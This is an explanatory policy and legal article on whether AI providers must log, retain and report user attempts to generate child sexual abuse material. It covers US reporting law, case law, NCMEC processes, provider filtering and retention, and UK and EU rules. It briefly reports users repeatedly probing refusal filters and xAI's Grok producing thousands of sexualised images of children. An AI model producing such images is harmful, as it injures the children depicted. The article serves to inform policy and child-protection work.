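# Should AI providers log, retain and report user attempts to generate abuse material?

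## Background: abuse material, the CyberTipline and what an AI service can see

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video that show the sexual abuse or sexualisation of a child. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, has given people a new way to make it, and some try to do so through commercial services such as ChatGPT. A company that runs such a service (a provider) processes every request on its own computers, so it can see, log, retain and report what users ask for. In the United States, it would report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that collects reports of child exploitation and forwards them to police. A report can lead investigators to a child in danger, but it can also expose an innocent person's private conversation to police.

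### What counts as abuse material

US statutes still use the older term "child pornography". NCMEC prefers "child sexual abuse material" (CSAM) because the images document abuse. NCMEC's *Child Sexual Abuse Material* cites a survey led by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection to explain why copies matter as well as the original crime. In that survey, 67% of survivors said the distribution of their images affected them differently from the hands-on abuse because the distribution never ends.

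The federal definition is in section 2256 of Title 18, the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*. It covers any "visual depiction" of sexually explicit conduct, computer-generated pictures included, if the picture meets one of these conditions:

- a real minor (anyone under eighteen) took part in its production;
- it is, or is "indistinguishable" from, a digital or computer-generated image of a minor engaging in such conduct;
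- someone created or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to be doing so.

AI-generated CSAM, meaning CSAM made or altered with generative AI, can meet any of them. People also ask AI systems for some material that meets none of them.

Altered images of a real child are the clearest case. A user has software turn a photograph of a child, perhaps a classmate or relative, into a sexual image. The law requires only that the child be recognisable as an actual person, by face or another distinguishing feature, and prosecutors need not prove who the child is. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, investigators and others identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. Offenders also use such images for blackmail, and some rework old abuse images of known victims into new ones.

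Realistic images that depict no real child raise harder legal questions. Congress first tried to ban them in 1996, by covering any picture of what "appears to be" a minor. The Congressional Research Service's briefing on the case law, *Child Pornography*, reports that in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court held the provision unconstitutional so far as it reached pictures made without actual minors. In 2003 Congress substituted the present test, under which an image counts if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford legal scholar, writes that the First Amendment does not protect altered pictures of an identifiable child, but that there is more room for dispute over generated images of wholly invented children.

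The "indistinguishable" test expressly excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings, although obscenity law can still reach some of them. The whole definition covers only visual depictions, so it excludes text, even a graphic story or chat. Providers' own rules go further. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) lists underage sexual roleplay among prohibited uses and pairs CSAM with a looser category, "child sexual exploitation material". A request can therefore break a provider's rules without asking for anything that federal law calls child pornography.

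### What counts as an attempt

For a provider, an attempt is a user's request or upload aimed at getting abuse material from an AI system, whether or not the system produces any. Criminal attempt is a narrower legal concept that generally requires proof that the person intended the crime and took a substantial step towards it. It is unclear in some jurisdictions how far a blocked prompt meets that test. OpenAI urged US states, in its policy proposals *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), to specify in statute that deliberate attempts remain prosecutable even when a safeguard stops the output.

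The evidence available to the provider varies considerably between attempts. In the simplest case, a text-only request, the user describes the image or story they want, and the provider has the text, the account and the time, but no file. The request may be explicit enough to leave little doubt about the user's intent, but it may also be a clumsy phrase, a curious teenager's test of the filter or a question from someone who studies abuse.

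When a user uploads existing CSAM, the file is illegal before the user asks for anything. OpenAI's 2025 account describes users who uploaded such files and asked the model to describe them in detail. Other users ask a system to alter the file. An upload gives the provider evidence of possession as well as of an attempt, and gives an investigator reason to ask where the file came from.

Some users upload an ordinary photograph of a child and ask the system to sexualise it. The photograph itself is lawful, and a search for known abuse images will not find it. Only the request reveals the purpose, so a provider that stored the photograph without the prompt would have no record of what the user tried to do. Yet such an attempt may point to a child whom the user knows.

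Sexual roleplay and fiction involving minors are the most ambiguous cases. OpenAI has seen users try to draw its models into both, sometimes while uploading CSAM as part of the story. It wrote in 2025 that it banned the accounts and reported them to NCMEC "when apparent CSAM is involved". This distinction is sensible because a written story with no file attached may show sexual interest in children, or it may be a novelist's or a survivor's attempt to write about abuse, and it is often impossible to tell which from the text alone.

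### NCMEC and the journey of a report

NCMEC has run the CyberTipline, its reporting system, since 1998, with support from the US Department of Justice. Members of the public can report to it, and federal law requires US providers to do so when they become aware of apparent CSAM. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, it received 21.3 million reports in 2025, 170,193 from the public and the other 21.18 million from providers. About 1.5 million of the reports had some link to generative AI. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but just over 300 submitted reports that year, and five of those accounted for more than three quarters of the total.

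These figures count reports, so they don't show how many offenders or children were involved. OpenAI said in its child-safety figures for the first half of 2025 that it may file several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that supplemental reports add to the total. Many of the files are also duplicates. Of the 29.4 million images providers sent NCMEC in 2025, 48% were unique, as were 28% of the 26.3 million videos.

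The provider starts a report by entering what it knows about the user and the incident and attaching any files. NCMEC then tries to work out where the user is, and sometimes who the child is. Its analysts label images by type of content and the child's apparent age. Hash-matching software compares the digital fingerprints of new files with those of files that staff have already labelled. This keeps analysts from viewing the same image again and leaves them more time for new ones, where abuse may be continuing. In 2025 NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

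NCMEC next sends the report to the police force best placed to act. Reports about users in the United States, 9% of the total, usually go to one of the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, regional units that specialise in such cases. About 77% concerned users abroad, and NCMEC has links with law enforcement in 170 countries and territories. The origin of the remaining 14% was unknown. Police who take up a case often send the provider a legal demand for more records, but by then the provider may have deleted them.

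NCMEC sorts reports into "referrals", which contain enough for police to act on, and "informational" reports, which contain too little or concern an image that has gone viral. It counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. These figures add up to more than the year's total, so neither gives an exact share of it. More than 10% of industry reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to tell where the offence took place. NCMEC must make every report available to law enforcement but has no control over what platforms include, according to *Briefly*, Global Child Exploitation Policy's guide to platform reporting.

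Even a complete report can be hard to prioritise. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a 2024 Stanford study by Pfefferkorn, drew on interviews with 66 people, including police, prosecutors, defence lawyers and platform staff. It found that two reports can look nearly identical to an officer even if one leads nowhere and the other would uncover hands-on abuse. The study predates most AI-linked reporting, but its finding is relevant to attempts to generate abuse material because a blocked prompt carries less information than most reports the system handled then.

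### One request through a hosted service

In hosted generation, the model runs on the provider's computers. Suppose a user of such a service types a request and attaches a photograph.

The request comes from an account, which may be linked to an email address, payment details and an IP address. Often the person is using an app that another company has built on the provider's model, and the provider then sees that company's account rather than the user's. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, recommends sending a stable, scrambled identifier for each end user, so that the two companies can trace misuse to one person without exchanging names.

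The service then checks what the user submits. OpenAI scans images and files for CSAM when users submit them, according to the documentation for its API, the interface through which developers use its models. Hash matching identifies known material. A classifier, a model that scores how likely a text or image is to break a rule, is used to detect material that no one has catalogued. Other classifiers score the words of the prompt.

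If the request passes, it reaches the model, which its developer has usually trained to refuse such requests. An output check then scores the model's response and can withhold it before the user sees it. The model itself stores nothing from the exchange. Microsoft, which hosts models from OpenAI and other companies for business customers, describes them as "stateless", so any record of the exchange is made by the software around the model.

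The service then stores a prompt log, which records what the user typed or uploaded, what the system returned, the account and the time. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may include prompts, responses and classifier scores. The company keeps them for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. If a classifier has flagged the exchange, a trained employee may read it. Microsoft's reviewers can open only exchanges that the monitoring system has flagged or that are part of a suspicious pattern.

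Deletion schedules vary. A conversation that a developer has stored on OpenAI's systems, for example, can stay there until the developer deletes it, long after the abuse log has expired. Some business customers obtain "zero data retention", under which OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses after processing the request, except images that the classifier flags as potential CSAM, which it retains for manual review. OpenAI does not mention text in this exception, so a written request for abuse material sent through such a customer's app may leave no copy at OpenAI, unless the customer is on one of the stricter terms that the company reserves for some models. In that case, whether a copy exists anywhere depends on the customer.

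Local generation removes nearly all of this visibility. The user downloads an open-weight model, whose files anyone can obtain and run, and uses it on a personal device. The model's developer sees no account, does not check prompts or outputs, and has no log to keep or delete.

### Four separate decisions

People who argue about "monitoring" often mean several different things. When a user attempts to generate abuse material, a provider makes at least four choices: whether to look at the attempt, whether to log it, how long to retain the log, and whether to report it. The provider can make each choice independently of the others.

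A provider can check content for abuse without storing it. Microsoft's automated review reads customers' prompts and responses but does not store them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a system that searches for patterns of misuse across many interactions and sends the company only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic, by contrast, had begun to require 30 days' retention from business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's design protects confidentiality better, but an alert without content gives a provider little to put in a report, which may be why flagged images remain an exception to zero retention.

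A provider can also act on an attempt without reporting it at once. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it reported all instances of CSAM, "including uploads and requests", and banned the accounts. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 16, 2026) introduced measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. Under these measures, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), a user who tries to find abusive material gets a warning, loses the conversation and cannot use ChatGPT for 24 hours. Repeated violations may lead to account closure or a report to the authorities.

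Retention is how long a provider keeps logs in the ordinary course of business, while preservation means keeping particular records for investigators because a report, a legal request or a court order requires it. A provider with very short retention can still preserve the few records that matter if it finds them before they expire.

Child-protection bodies want providers to look for abuse material and send reports that police can use. NCMEC publishes the names of companies whose reports often lack a location. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds and removes abuse images, has called for EU action after it found more AI-made images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Privacy advocates want less collection and shorter retention, and they worry that records gathered to protect children will serve other purposes or expose people who did nothing wrong. Part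 of their concern is the reporting system's incentives, which Techdirt, a technology-policy site, has called "completely messed up" despite good intentions. The Stanford researcher Shelby Grossman made a related point in The Star's *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline* (2024). She said a platform risks a fine if it knows of CSAM and doesn't report it, so it reports borderline images, and police receive pictures of people who are plainly adults. Providers want legal certainty. OpenAI has asked states for a safe harbour that would cover good-faith detection, reporting, evidence preservation and safety testing, and it wants to keep promising its business customers that no one at OpenAI will read their data.

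## Deciding whether US law requires a report of an attempt

US law requires a provider to report CSAM that it knows a user has uploaded. It is much less clear whether a provider must report a typed request that its system refuses. That depends on how one reads section 2258A of Title 18, the federal reporting statute.

### What section 2258A requires

The duty is in the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*. A provider "shall" report to the CyberTipline, "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of facts from which there is an "apparent violation" of a listed federal crime. The word "apparent" matters, because it means a provider need not be sure that a crime took place. The listed crimes are:

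- offences involving child pornography, including its production, distribution, receipt and possession (sections 2251, 2251A, 2252, 2252A, 2252B and 2260);
- sex trafficking of a minor (section 1591);
- persuading or enticing a minor into illegal sexual activity, or trying to (section 2422(b)).

For AI-generated images the important entry is section 2252A, which relies on the definition of child pornography that takes in computer-generated pictures.

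Under a separate clause, a provider "may" report facts indicating that a listed offence involving child pornography "may be planned or imminent", but has no duty to. Congress adopted this division between "shall" and "may" in a 2018 amendment, whose text is in the Congressional Record (2018).

The statute does not define "actual knowledge". An employee who opens a flagged file and recognises it as CSAM clearly has it, while a company that only should have suspected a violation does not. Automated systems fall in between. Traverse Legal's *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?*, a law firm's guide for AI businesses, counts automated detection among the ways a company can gain actual knowledge, and advises companies to define the term in a written procedure. Many providers already send reports without human review when an uploaded file matches known CSAM, so they treat a match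 as enough. A classifier's score is weaker evidence because it is only an estimate. It is weaker still when the company receives no content with it, as with the OpenAI alerts that contain only a category and a severity. It's hard to see how a company could know the facts of a violation from such an alert alone.

Subsection (f) of section 2258A further limits the duty by stating that providers need not monitor users or their communications, or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for violations. One reason is that a scanning mandate could make companies agents of the government under the Fourth Amendment, as Techdirt explains, quoting the 2024 Stanford study. Combined with the knowledge standard, subsection (f) means that a provider that never looks will seldom have anything it must report, while one that inspects more takes on more duties. An AI service that filters prompts benefits less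 from this exemption than a file-storage company does, because it already inspects what users submit.

A provider that "knowingly and willfully" fails to report faces a fine. The maximum is $850,000 for the first failure and $1 million for each later one if the provider has at least 100 million monthly active users, and $600,000 and $850,000 if it has fewer. The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act, set these amounts when it became law on 7 May 2024. The previous maximums were $150,000 and $300,000 for providers of any size.

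The REPORT Act also lengthened the preservation period for reported material from 90 days to a year, and it added trafficking and enticement to the crimes providers must report. This matters for chatbots because neither crime requires an image. If a user pastes in a conversation with a child and asks for help persuading the child to meet for sex, the provider may know of an apparent violation of section 2422(b), and if so it must report. The Act allowed NCMEC to publish advice on recognising the two crimes, and NCMEC's *Guidelines on Identifiers of Online Enticement and Child Sex Trafficking* (2024) describes warning signs such as threats, offers of money and plans to meet. The guidelines create no obligations beyond those in the law.

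### Whether an AI service is a "provider"

Section 2258A applies only to a "provider", and the statute does not mention AI. According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, a provider is either an electronic communication service provider or a remote computing service. An electronic communication service, such as email, lets people send messages. A remote computing service offers the public "computer storage or processing services" through an electronic communications system, a definition the U.S. Code takes from the law on stored communications.

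A hosted model fits the second description fairly well. The user sends text or a picture over the internet, and the company's computers process it and return a response. NAAG, the National Association of Attorneys General, wrote in August 2026 that the reporting obligations extend to AI companies, and Traverse Legal advises its AI clients on the same basis. The large companies act as if they are covered. Google, for example, reported more than 600 instances in 2024 of users uploading apparent CSAM as prompts to its generative AI products.

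An AI company could argue that the definition doesn't cover it, because Congress wrote it in the 1980s for businesses that stored or processed a customer's own data, and a chatbot that composes a new story or picture does something rather different. But the company would gain little by winning that argument. The legal immunity for reporting to the CyberTipline also belongs to "providers", so a company that escaped the duty to report could lose the immunity too.

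The definition matters more in borderline cases. A firm that runs a model only for its own employees does not offer processing to the public. A developer that publishes an open-weight model without running a service does not process anything for anyone. Where one company builds an app on another's model, both may be providers, and the duty falls on whichever has actual knowledge.

### What Ashcroft leaves unprotected

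Trying to obtain a lawful image is not a crime, so whether a refused prompt was a criminal attempt depends partly on what the user would have received. The leading case on images of children who do not exist is still *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

The Supreme Court had held in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that the First Amendment does not protect sexual images made with real children, because making them harms the children. The government wanted the same treatment for images made without real children. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) reviews the government's arguments and the Court's replies. The government argued that such images could encourage abusers or help them seduce children, and the Court replied that the government cannot ban speech on the ground that it might encourage crime. The government also argued that real and virtual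 images share a market, and the Court replied that making a virtual image involves no abuse to deter. Finally, the government argued that better technology would make it hard for prosecutors to prove that a child in a picture was real, and the Court replied that the government may not ban protected speech in order to suppress unprotected speech.

Image generators have made that last worry far more serious than it was in 2002, but the ruling stands. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court confirmed that people may trade in simulated material if they offer and seek it as simulated.

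Photographs and videos of real abuse remain unprotected after *Ashcroft*. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question treat ordinary pictures of an identifiable child that someone has made sexual as unprotected too. The Eighth Circuit disagreed in 2014 but still upheld the conviction before it. Pfefferkorn also sees a strong argument for banning images from a model whose training data included real abuse images.

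The First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether or not they depict a real child. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Section 1466A of Title 18 applies this rule to drawings, cartoons and other pictures of minors, and expressly does not require that the minor exist. Most sexually explicit pictures of children would probably be obscene under this test, but some might not. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit reversed a conviction over a simple drawing of an adolescent girl because it did not find the drawing patently offensive.

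Section 1466A is therefore the safest basis for prosecuting someone over a picture of an invented child. Prosecutors used to neglect it. Pfefferkorn found 7,475 court decisions citing section 2252A by December 2023 and only 138 citing section 1466A. By early 2026 she had seen the Justice Department use section 1466A in at least half a dozen cases over wholly AI-made images, including the Anderegg prosecution in Wisconsin. But Congress left it off the list of offences in section 2258A, so providers have no duty to report it.

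Congress has been slow to change this. The ENFORCE Act would give section 1466A offences the same consequences as child pornography offences, such as sex-offender registration, but it would not add section 1466A to the reporting list. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2025, according to *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Lee, Kennedy Bill to Prosecute AI-Generated CSAM Passes Senate Unanimously* (2025), from Senator Cornyn's office. It was still pending in the House in August 2026. Another bill, H.R. 6719, would expand the reporting requirements. The House passed it in January 2026, and it had reached the Senate by March, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket.

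### The refused prompt

If a user types a request for a realistic sexual image of a child, uploads nothing, and is refused, the provider has only the text of the request. Text is not child pornography under section 2256, so the provider can have a duty to report only if sending the request is itself an apparent crime.

There is a serious argument that US law requires a provider to report a user's attempt. Section 2252A punishes attempts to receive or possess child pornography as well as completed offenses. A criminal attempt requires intent and a substantial step, and an explicit request can supply both, because its words show what the user wanted and sending it is all the user has to do. After that, only the provider's filter prevents the result. Courts don't usually excuse a defendant because the crime turned out to be impossible, which is why police can arrest a man who arranges to meet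 a "child" who is really an officer. The duty to report also requires the provider to know only of an apparent violation, which is well short of what a jury would need to convict.

AI companies' caution about testing their models lends some support to the view that a prompt may itself be criminal. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix (2026), in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, that there is legal risk in testing whether a model will produce CSAM, because "technically you are requesting the production of child pornography". The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which drew on 52 interviews, also found that legal risk was holding back such tests. A company that fears its testers' prompts may be criminal would struggle to argue that a user's prompt is not. But a lawyer's fear of prosecution doesn't establish that a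 prompt is criminal, and part of the risk to a tester comes from possessing the resulting image.

One objection to a duty to report is that Congress made reports of planned or imminent crimes voluntary, and a refused request might seem to belong in that category. But a criminal attempt is already a crime, and the voluntary "may" clause would still cover people who discuss a plan without acting on it. A stronger objection is that the mandatory "shall" clause applies to a violation of section 2252A "that involves child pornography", and after a refusal there is none. A crime aimed at obtaining child pornography arguably "involves" it, but a court could reasonably read the phrase either way.

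If the user wanted a picture of an invented child, the result might have been lawful under *Ashcroft*, or unlawful only under section 1466A, which is not on the list of reportable offenses. Section 2252A also prohibits soliciting purported child pornography, and the Court upheld that provision in *Williams*. But the request must reflect a belief that the material shows an actual minor or is an obscene depiction of one. Someone who asks a machine to invent a child does not believe the child is real, so whether the request is an offense again depends on obscenity.

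The evidence of intent also varies. Under the statute's wording, there is a good case that a detailed request, reworded and repeated after each refusal, is an apparent criminal attempt, because it is hard to explain innocently. The case is poor for a single vague sentence, which could easily have an innocent explanation.

NCMEC's public statements do not settle whether the law requires a report of an attempt. DeLaune (2025), the organisation's chief executive, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that offenders use text to make chatbots pose as children, to get instructions for abuse, and to make new CSAM, but she did not say which uses trigger the duty to report. NCMEC does accept reports of attempts, though that doesn't mean the law required them. A memo by the North Dakota Legislature mentions tips about users who tried to generate CSAM by uploading files and using text prompts.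 But the CyberTipline form has a single box for generative AI, and Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, pointed out in January 2026 that without further detail nobody can tell a report of a text-only prompt from a report of a newly generated image.

Lawyers who write about AI services tend to distinguish text from images. Traverse Legal says the mandatory reporting duty applies to "apparent child sexual abuse material", which a refused text prompt never produces. Its companion guide, *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, explains that section 1466A regulates visual depictions, so a text-only service needs a different analysis from an image generator, though other laws may still apply to it. Pfefferkorn similarly told Hendrix that text chats raise a different set of issues from images, where a company's risk of liability is much clearer.

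Providers tend to report when in doubt, because they can be fined only for failing to report and the immunity covers most mistakes. Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) quotes a platform employee who told the Stanford researchers that "All companies are reporting everything to NCMEC for fear of missing something." The law gives providers less reason than this to report a refused prompt. The fine applies only to a knowing and wilful failure, and a company that reviewed an ambiguous request and concluded in good faith that it had no duty to report would be difficult to penalise.

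### Five attempts under the statute

The table applies section 2258A to five attempts on a hosted service, assuming that the provider has actual knowledge of each.

| What the user does | Closest listed crime | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads CSAM | Possession, receipt or distribution (sections 2252 and 2252A) | Must report |
| Uploads a clothed photo of a real child and asks the system to sexualise it; the system refuses | Criminal attempt involving an altered image of an identifiable minor (section 2252A) | Unsettled between must and may; a strong case for must |
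| Types a request for a realistic image; the system refuses | Attempted receipt or possession (section 2252A) | Unsettled between must and may |
| Types the same request; the system produces the image | Receipt or possession (section 2252A) | Must report |
| Asks for a written story, with no image | None | No duty; may report if the text points to a planned offence involving images |

With uploaded CSAM, the system's response makes no difference, because the user already had the file. But it can be uncertain whether the file is CSAM at all. The definition includes "lascivious exhibition" of a child's genitals or pubic area, and courts often decide what is lascivious using the Dost factors, which Stamos (2026) sets out in *Online Child Sexual Exploitation*. These include the focus of the picture, the setting, the pose, the child's clothing and whether the picture seems designed to arouse the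 viewer. A parent's photograph of a rash would normally fall outside the definition, but Pfefferkorn notes that platforms have reported pictures that parents took for a doctor, with severe consequences for the families.

The request involving the clothed photograph is closer to requiring a report than the text-only request. The child is real, so the user has little defence under *Ashcroft*, and the photograph and instruction together are good evidence of intent. But a user who wants a child shown in a bikini may be asking for something harmful that still falls short of "sexually explicit conduct". NAAG cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children in eleven days, and calls them CSAM, but some may fall outside the federal definition for the same reason.

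The other doubt is whether the offence covers private use. Pfefferkorn reads section 2252A as banning people from distributing altered images of an identifiable child, or producing them with intent to distribute, but not from making or keeping them privately. On that reading, a user who wanted the picture only for private use would not have attempted a crime under section 2252A. But the Fifth Circuit upheld a conviction for possessing such images in *United States v. Mecham* (2020), which is hard to reconcile with her view. A provider can act without resolving this. A user who has just been refused may well try another tool, so the provider can report under the "may" clause either way. It also has reason to report because a child nearby may need help.

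Whether a provider must report a refused text request depends partly on the kind of picture the user wanted. A request for something that looks like a photograph points to section 2252A. If the user wanted a cartoon, the relevant crime is under section 1466A, and the provider has no duty to report the request.

Once the system produces a realistic image that an ordinary viewer would think showed an actual minor, the image is apparent child pornography under the "indistinguishable" test, provided that the conduct it shows is explicit enough. (For this category, section 2256 uses a narrower definition of sexual conduct, which generally requires a "graphic" or "lascivious" depiction.) The user might later argue that the image is protected speech because the child is invented, but a court would decide that. The duty to report depends on what is apparent, and a moderator cannot tell from the picture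 whether it resembles a real child or what was in the model's training data. The company also faces legal risk of its own, since its system made the image. Section 230, which shields online services from many claims over what users post, gives no protection from federal criminal law.

A written story is the clearest case in which a provider has no duty to report. It is not a visual depiction, so it falls outside both the child pornography definition and section 1466A. General obscenity laws can apply to writing, but they are not on the list of offenses that trigger the reporting duty either. A provider can still ban the user under its own rules. It should be more careful about sending the story to NCMEC, because federal privacy law can restrict disclosure of users' communications, and the exception for CyberTipline reports depends on section 2258A. The answer changes if the story seems to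 describe something the user is doing, or planning to do, to a real child.

### State laws and prompt-based attempts

In an April 2026 blueprint, OpenAI recommended that state criminal laws expressly prohibit attempts to produce, solicit, upload, distribute or traffic in CSAM, including attempts that involve digital manipulation or AI generation. OpenAI argues that this would let police act before any illegal image exists and pursue people who repeatedly test the safeguards.

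The proposal would help prosecutors more than it would help providers work out their federal duty. Section 2258A lists only federal crimes, so a new state offence would not turn a voluntary report into a mandatory one. It could, however, make the report more useful to local police. Under *Ashcroft*, a state also can't punish someone for attempting to make an image that the First Amendment protects. Laws aimed at requests for obscene images, or for sexual images of an identifiable child, would be much safer from a First Amendment challenge.

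Most states already have laws on the images themselves. OpenAI cites a count by Enough Abuse, a campaign group, which found that 45 states had criminalised AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025. Five states and the District of Columbia had not. More than half of those laws dated from 2024 or 2025. NAAG counted a narrower group in July 2026 and found that at least thirty states had amended their child pornography statutes to cover generative AI expressly. Neither count covers whether states treat a refused prompt as a crime.

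The state laws differ in ways that would matter for attempts. Alabama and Arkansas require an image to be "virtually indistinguishable" from a real minor, while California's law covers AI-generated material showing what "appears to be" a person under 18. The Supreme Court rejected almost the same wording in 2002. Texas has made it a separate felony to use a child's image with the intent to train an AI model to produce CSAM, and Wyoming has criminalised developing AI systems designed to produce it.

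### Sexual images of adults

Federal law does not require platforms to report a nonconsensual intimate image of an adult to NCMEC or the police. The Take It Down Act, in force since May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of a real person without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

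The duties also begin at different points. A provider must report CSAM once it knows about it, while a platform's duty to remove a sexual image of an adult starts when the victim complains. This makes sense because a moderator cannot tell from a picture whether an adult consented to it. Children can use the removal process too, so a platform may have to both report a sexual deepfake of a fourteen-year-old and remove it within 48 hours.

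Traverse Legal warns companies against sending every kind of illegal content to law enforcement, because this can cause as many problems as failing to make a legally required report. For example, if a system refuses a request for a sexual image of a named adult, there is no published image to remove, and the Take It Down Act does not require the provider to report anything. The company may still want to suspend the account under its own rules.

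## What the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia require

A US provider with users abroad must consider other countries' laws as well as section 2258A. The United Kingdom has required many online services to report abuse material since April 2026. Australia's binding standards, in force since December 2024, name generative AI. The European Union permits scanning under certain conditions, and since 2022 has been negotiating a law that would go further. None of the three clearly requires a chatbot company to report a typed request that its system refuses.

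### The UK duty to report to the National Crime Agency

The Online Safety Act 2023 sets out what internet services must do about illegal content in the UK, and the regulator Ofcom enforces it. Since 7 April 2026 the Act has required user-to-user services (those on which users can encounter one another's content) to report child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content to the National Crime Agency (NCA). Ofcom's *Duty to report child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content* explains that a UK provider must report all the CSEA content it detects, while a foreign provider need report only content with a link to the UK. According to the NCA, the link can be the place where someone generated or uploaded the content, the suspect's nationality or location, or the suspected victim's location.

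The duty to report covers whatever a service detects, for instance through hash matching or a user's complaint. It does not require the service to search, although Ofcom's separate codes of practice recommend hash matching for some services. Regulations set the format and timing of reports and the rules on retaining data. A provider that ignores the duty risks a penalty of up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

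A report to NCMEC counts under the UK rules, and Ofcom tells providers not to send the same content to the NCA as well, because NCMEC already passes UK cases to it. An American AI company that reports thoroughly to NCMEC therefore has little new to do, except where something is an offence in Britain but not reportable in the United States. The most likely example is a sexual cartoon of a child. UK law bans possession of many such pictures, but section 2258A doesn't require providers to report them.

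Many chatbots fall outside these rules altogether. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), a law firm's summary from March 2026, explains that the Act covers a chatbot only if it operates as a user-to-user service, operates as a search service or publishes pornographic content. The category makes a large difference to reporting:

- A chatbot whose users can share its output with one another is a user-to-user service, so its provider has had to report since April. Ofcom took this view of shared output in a November 2024 letter, which DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act chatbots and gen AI* describes.
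- A chatbot that searches the web may be a search service. The reporting duty will apply to search services too, but Ofcom gives no start date beyond "a later date".
- A generator that only publishes pornography must check its users' ages, but the reporting duty does not extend to it.

The Online Safety Act covered Grok because it operated on the social network X, where users shared its images. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 about sexual deepfakes of real people, including children, and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), published on 3 February, set out the next steps and the Act's limits for AI chatbots. A standalone image generator could have produced the same pictures in private sessions and fallen outside the Act.

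Even on a service the Act covers, the duty probably does not cover a refused prompt. The duty concerns content that amounts to an offence, and the Act's definition of a user-to-user service depends on what other users may encounter. A typed request that only the provider saw is not an image, and no other user could encounter it. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* (2026) gives ChatGPT's search function as an example of where the company protects users from illegal content. It does not mention the NCA, but OpenAI's reports to NCMEC still reach the agency if they concern UK users.

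### The EU's scanning exception

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 generally forbids communications providers from inspecting what users send one another unless the users consent. Since 21 December 2020 it has covered messaging apps, webmail and internet calling services as well as phone companies. Some of those services were already scanning for abuse images, so in 2021 the EU passed a temporary exception that let them continue, and in 2024 it extended the exception to 3 April 2026.

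The temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive then lapsed. The European Commission wanted to extend it by two years. The Parliament preferred to end it in August 2027 and wanted providers to look for new images or grooming only where someone had made a concrete report, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. Talks with the Council, which represents national governments, failed. Members of the Parliament then rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, was gravely concerned about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would keep scanning anyway, according to Agence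 Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants*.

The EU restored the exception in July 2026 with Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, which runs until 3 April 2028. At the Parliament's insistence it excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. The final text, from the Council of the EU (2026), leaves scanning voluntary but attaches conditions to it:

- A person must confirm any newly found image or suspected grooming before the provider reports it. A match with a known image needs no such check.
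- The provider may keep the data for at most 12 months after identifying the suspected abuse.
- The provider must publish a yearly report that includes its error rates and its legal ground for sending data outside the EU.
- The provider must report every "reasoned and verified suspicion" without delay, either to police or to an organisation that acts against child sexual abuse.

### Whether a chatbot conversation is an interpersonal communication

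These conditions bind an AI company only if a conversation with its chatbot is an interpersonal communication, and it probably isn't. The European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 directive, defines the term as an exchange of information between a finite number of persons who decide who receives it. The directive's preamble limits this to natural persons and excludes websites and exchanges between machines. Someone who types a prompt into ChatGPT is communicating with OpenAI's software, not using it to reach another person.

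The same preamble could also support the opposite view. It includes communications with a company if a natural person is involved on at least one side, and a prompt could be seen as a message to the company that runs the model. But this reading would have odd results. The July regulation allows providers to detect abuse images and the solicitation of children. A typed request to a machine is neither, so the exception would not protect a provider that looked for such requests. The regulation also bars text scanners that can "deduce the substance of the content", which a chatbot has to do to answer.

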